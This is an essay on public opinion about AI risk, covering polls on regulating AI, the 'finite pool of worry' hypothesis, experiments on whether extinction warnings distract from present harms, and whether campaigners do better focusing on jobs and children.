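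Some survey questions make slowing down sound like common sense by presenting it as the way to avoid mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if this delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if this led to mistakes. Since respondents could not choose a different combination of speed and care, the result shows that people dislike mistakes.

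Polls with better questions still find wide support for regulating AI, however. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This support doesn't seem to depend on fear of extinction. Engagious found that people backed six policies on AI whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Its later proposals include a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips. Legislators may not need to convince people that AI could kill them in order to pass such laws.

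Support for regulating AI looks weaker when people are asked about an actual political dispute. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and only 11% were unsure. But when the same people were asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were unsure. Companies that want fewer rules follow such disputes closely. If most of the voters who want more rules do not, the companies can win without changing public opinion.

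### The finite pool of worry

People may have no worry to spare for AI. The psychologist Elke Weber and colleagues proposed that everyone has a "finite pool of worry", so when concern about one danger rises, concern about others falls. In an early study of farmers in Argentina, more worry about one kind of risk, such as the climate, was associated with less worry about another, such as politics, even though the neglected risk had not become smaller.

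If this is right, war and high prices would push AI out of people's minds, and people who became frightened of extinction would care less about the harms AI is already doing.

COVID-19 let researchers test the idea, because a frightening new danger reached almost everyone at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and the respondents considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Matthew Sisco and colleagues studied the United States, Italy and China, and found that people who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about climate change too. But attention to climate change did fall, with people posting less about it on social media as they posted more about the pandemic.

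Climate change may be a special case, since people had known about it for decades and many had firm views. A newer and vaguer worry, like the fear of AI, might be easier to displace. But worries tend to rise together in other cases too. In the YouGov poll about nine causes of extinction, one person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants who feared AI also gave higher estimates for unrelated catastrophes.

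The difference between worry and attention helps explain the polls on salience. People can worry about something for years but seldom think about it, as many do with earthquakes. They will say they are concerned if a pollster asks about it, but when asked for their top two issues, they will name whatever has been on their minds that week. Limiting the answer to two issues also means that AI can make the list only by displacing another issue, however worried people are about it.

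### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

When experts began warning in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, some critics objected that these warnings would distract the public from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis predicts this kind of distraction, since it holds that people who become more worried about one risk become less worried about others.

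Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms.

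Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with, and other polls show the same pattern. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

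The experiments are large and test the prediction directly, so they are good evidence that extinction stories don't reduce people's stated concern about other harms. But they don't show what happens after months of such coverage, or how it affects newspapers and parliaments, where attention really is limited. A newspaper has only one front page, and a committee that spends a week on runaway AI can't spend the same week on biased hiring software. A critic could accept the results and still argue that extinction stories distract these institutions from other harms.

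### Campaigning on jobs and children

Because people already worry more about everyday harms, some campaigners want to start with those. Trippenbach and colleagues, who attributed the failure of extinction warnings to fear of death in their 2025 paper, tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children were the most effective at making people want to act, while messages about extinction were the least effective in every demographic group. The researchers concluded that campaigners should mobilise people over everyday harms first. This would make AI a more prominent public issue, and public pressure could then lead to rules that also reduce the larger dangers.

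Trippenbach and colleagues campaign on AI risk, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works. This doesn't obviously bias them toward messages about jobs and children, and people who fear extinction might have preferred the opposite result. But they measured what people said after reading a message, and good intentions often fade, as they did among viewers of *The Day After*.

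Another of their claims, that public concern about extinction was not growing, no longer holds. Among liberals, concern was 19 points higher in September 2026 than in 2023. The ranking of the messages may have changed too. In 2025, warnings of extinction came mostly from campaigners and a few researchers. A year later, people had also heard them from the heads of the leading companies, and someone who once thought the idea absurd might now find it alarming. Nobody seems to have repeated the test since the September warnings.

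Some evidence from 2026 still supports the advice. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The voters who turned against data centers were also thinking about their own communities.

A movement built on everyday harms might also win laws that do not address the largest risks. Parents who are angry about chatbots may be satisfied with age limits, and workers who fear for their jobs with retraining or a guaranteed income. None of these measures would stop a company from building a system it could not control. Independent safety tests or limits on the most powerful systems might reduce both kinds of danger, but campaigners would have to persuade people who joined because of everyday harms to keep campaigning because of the larger risks.
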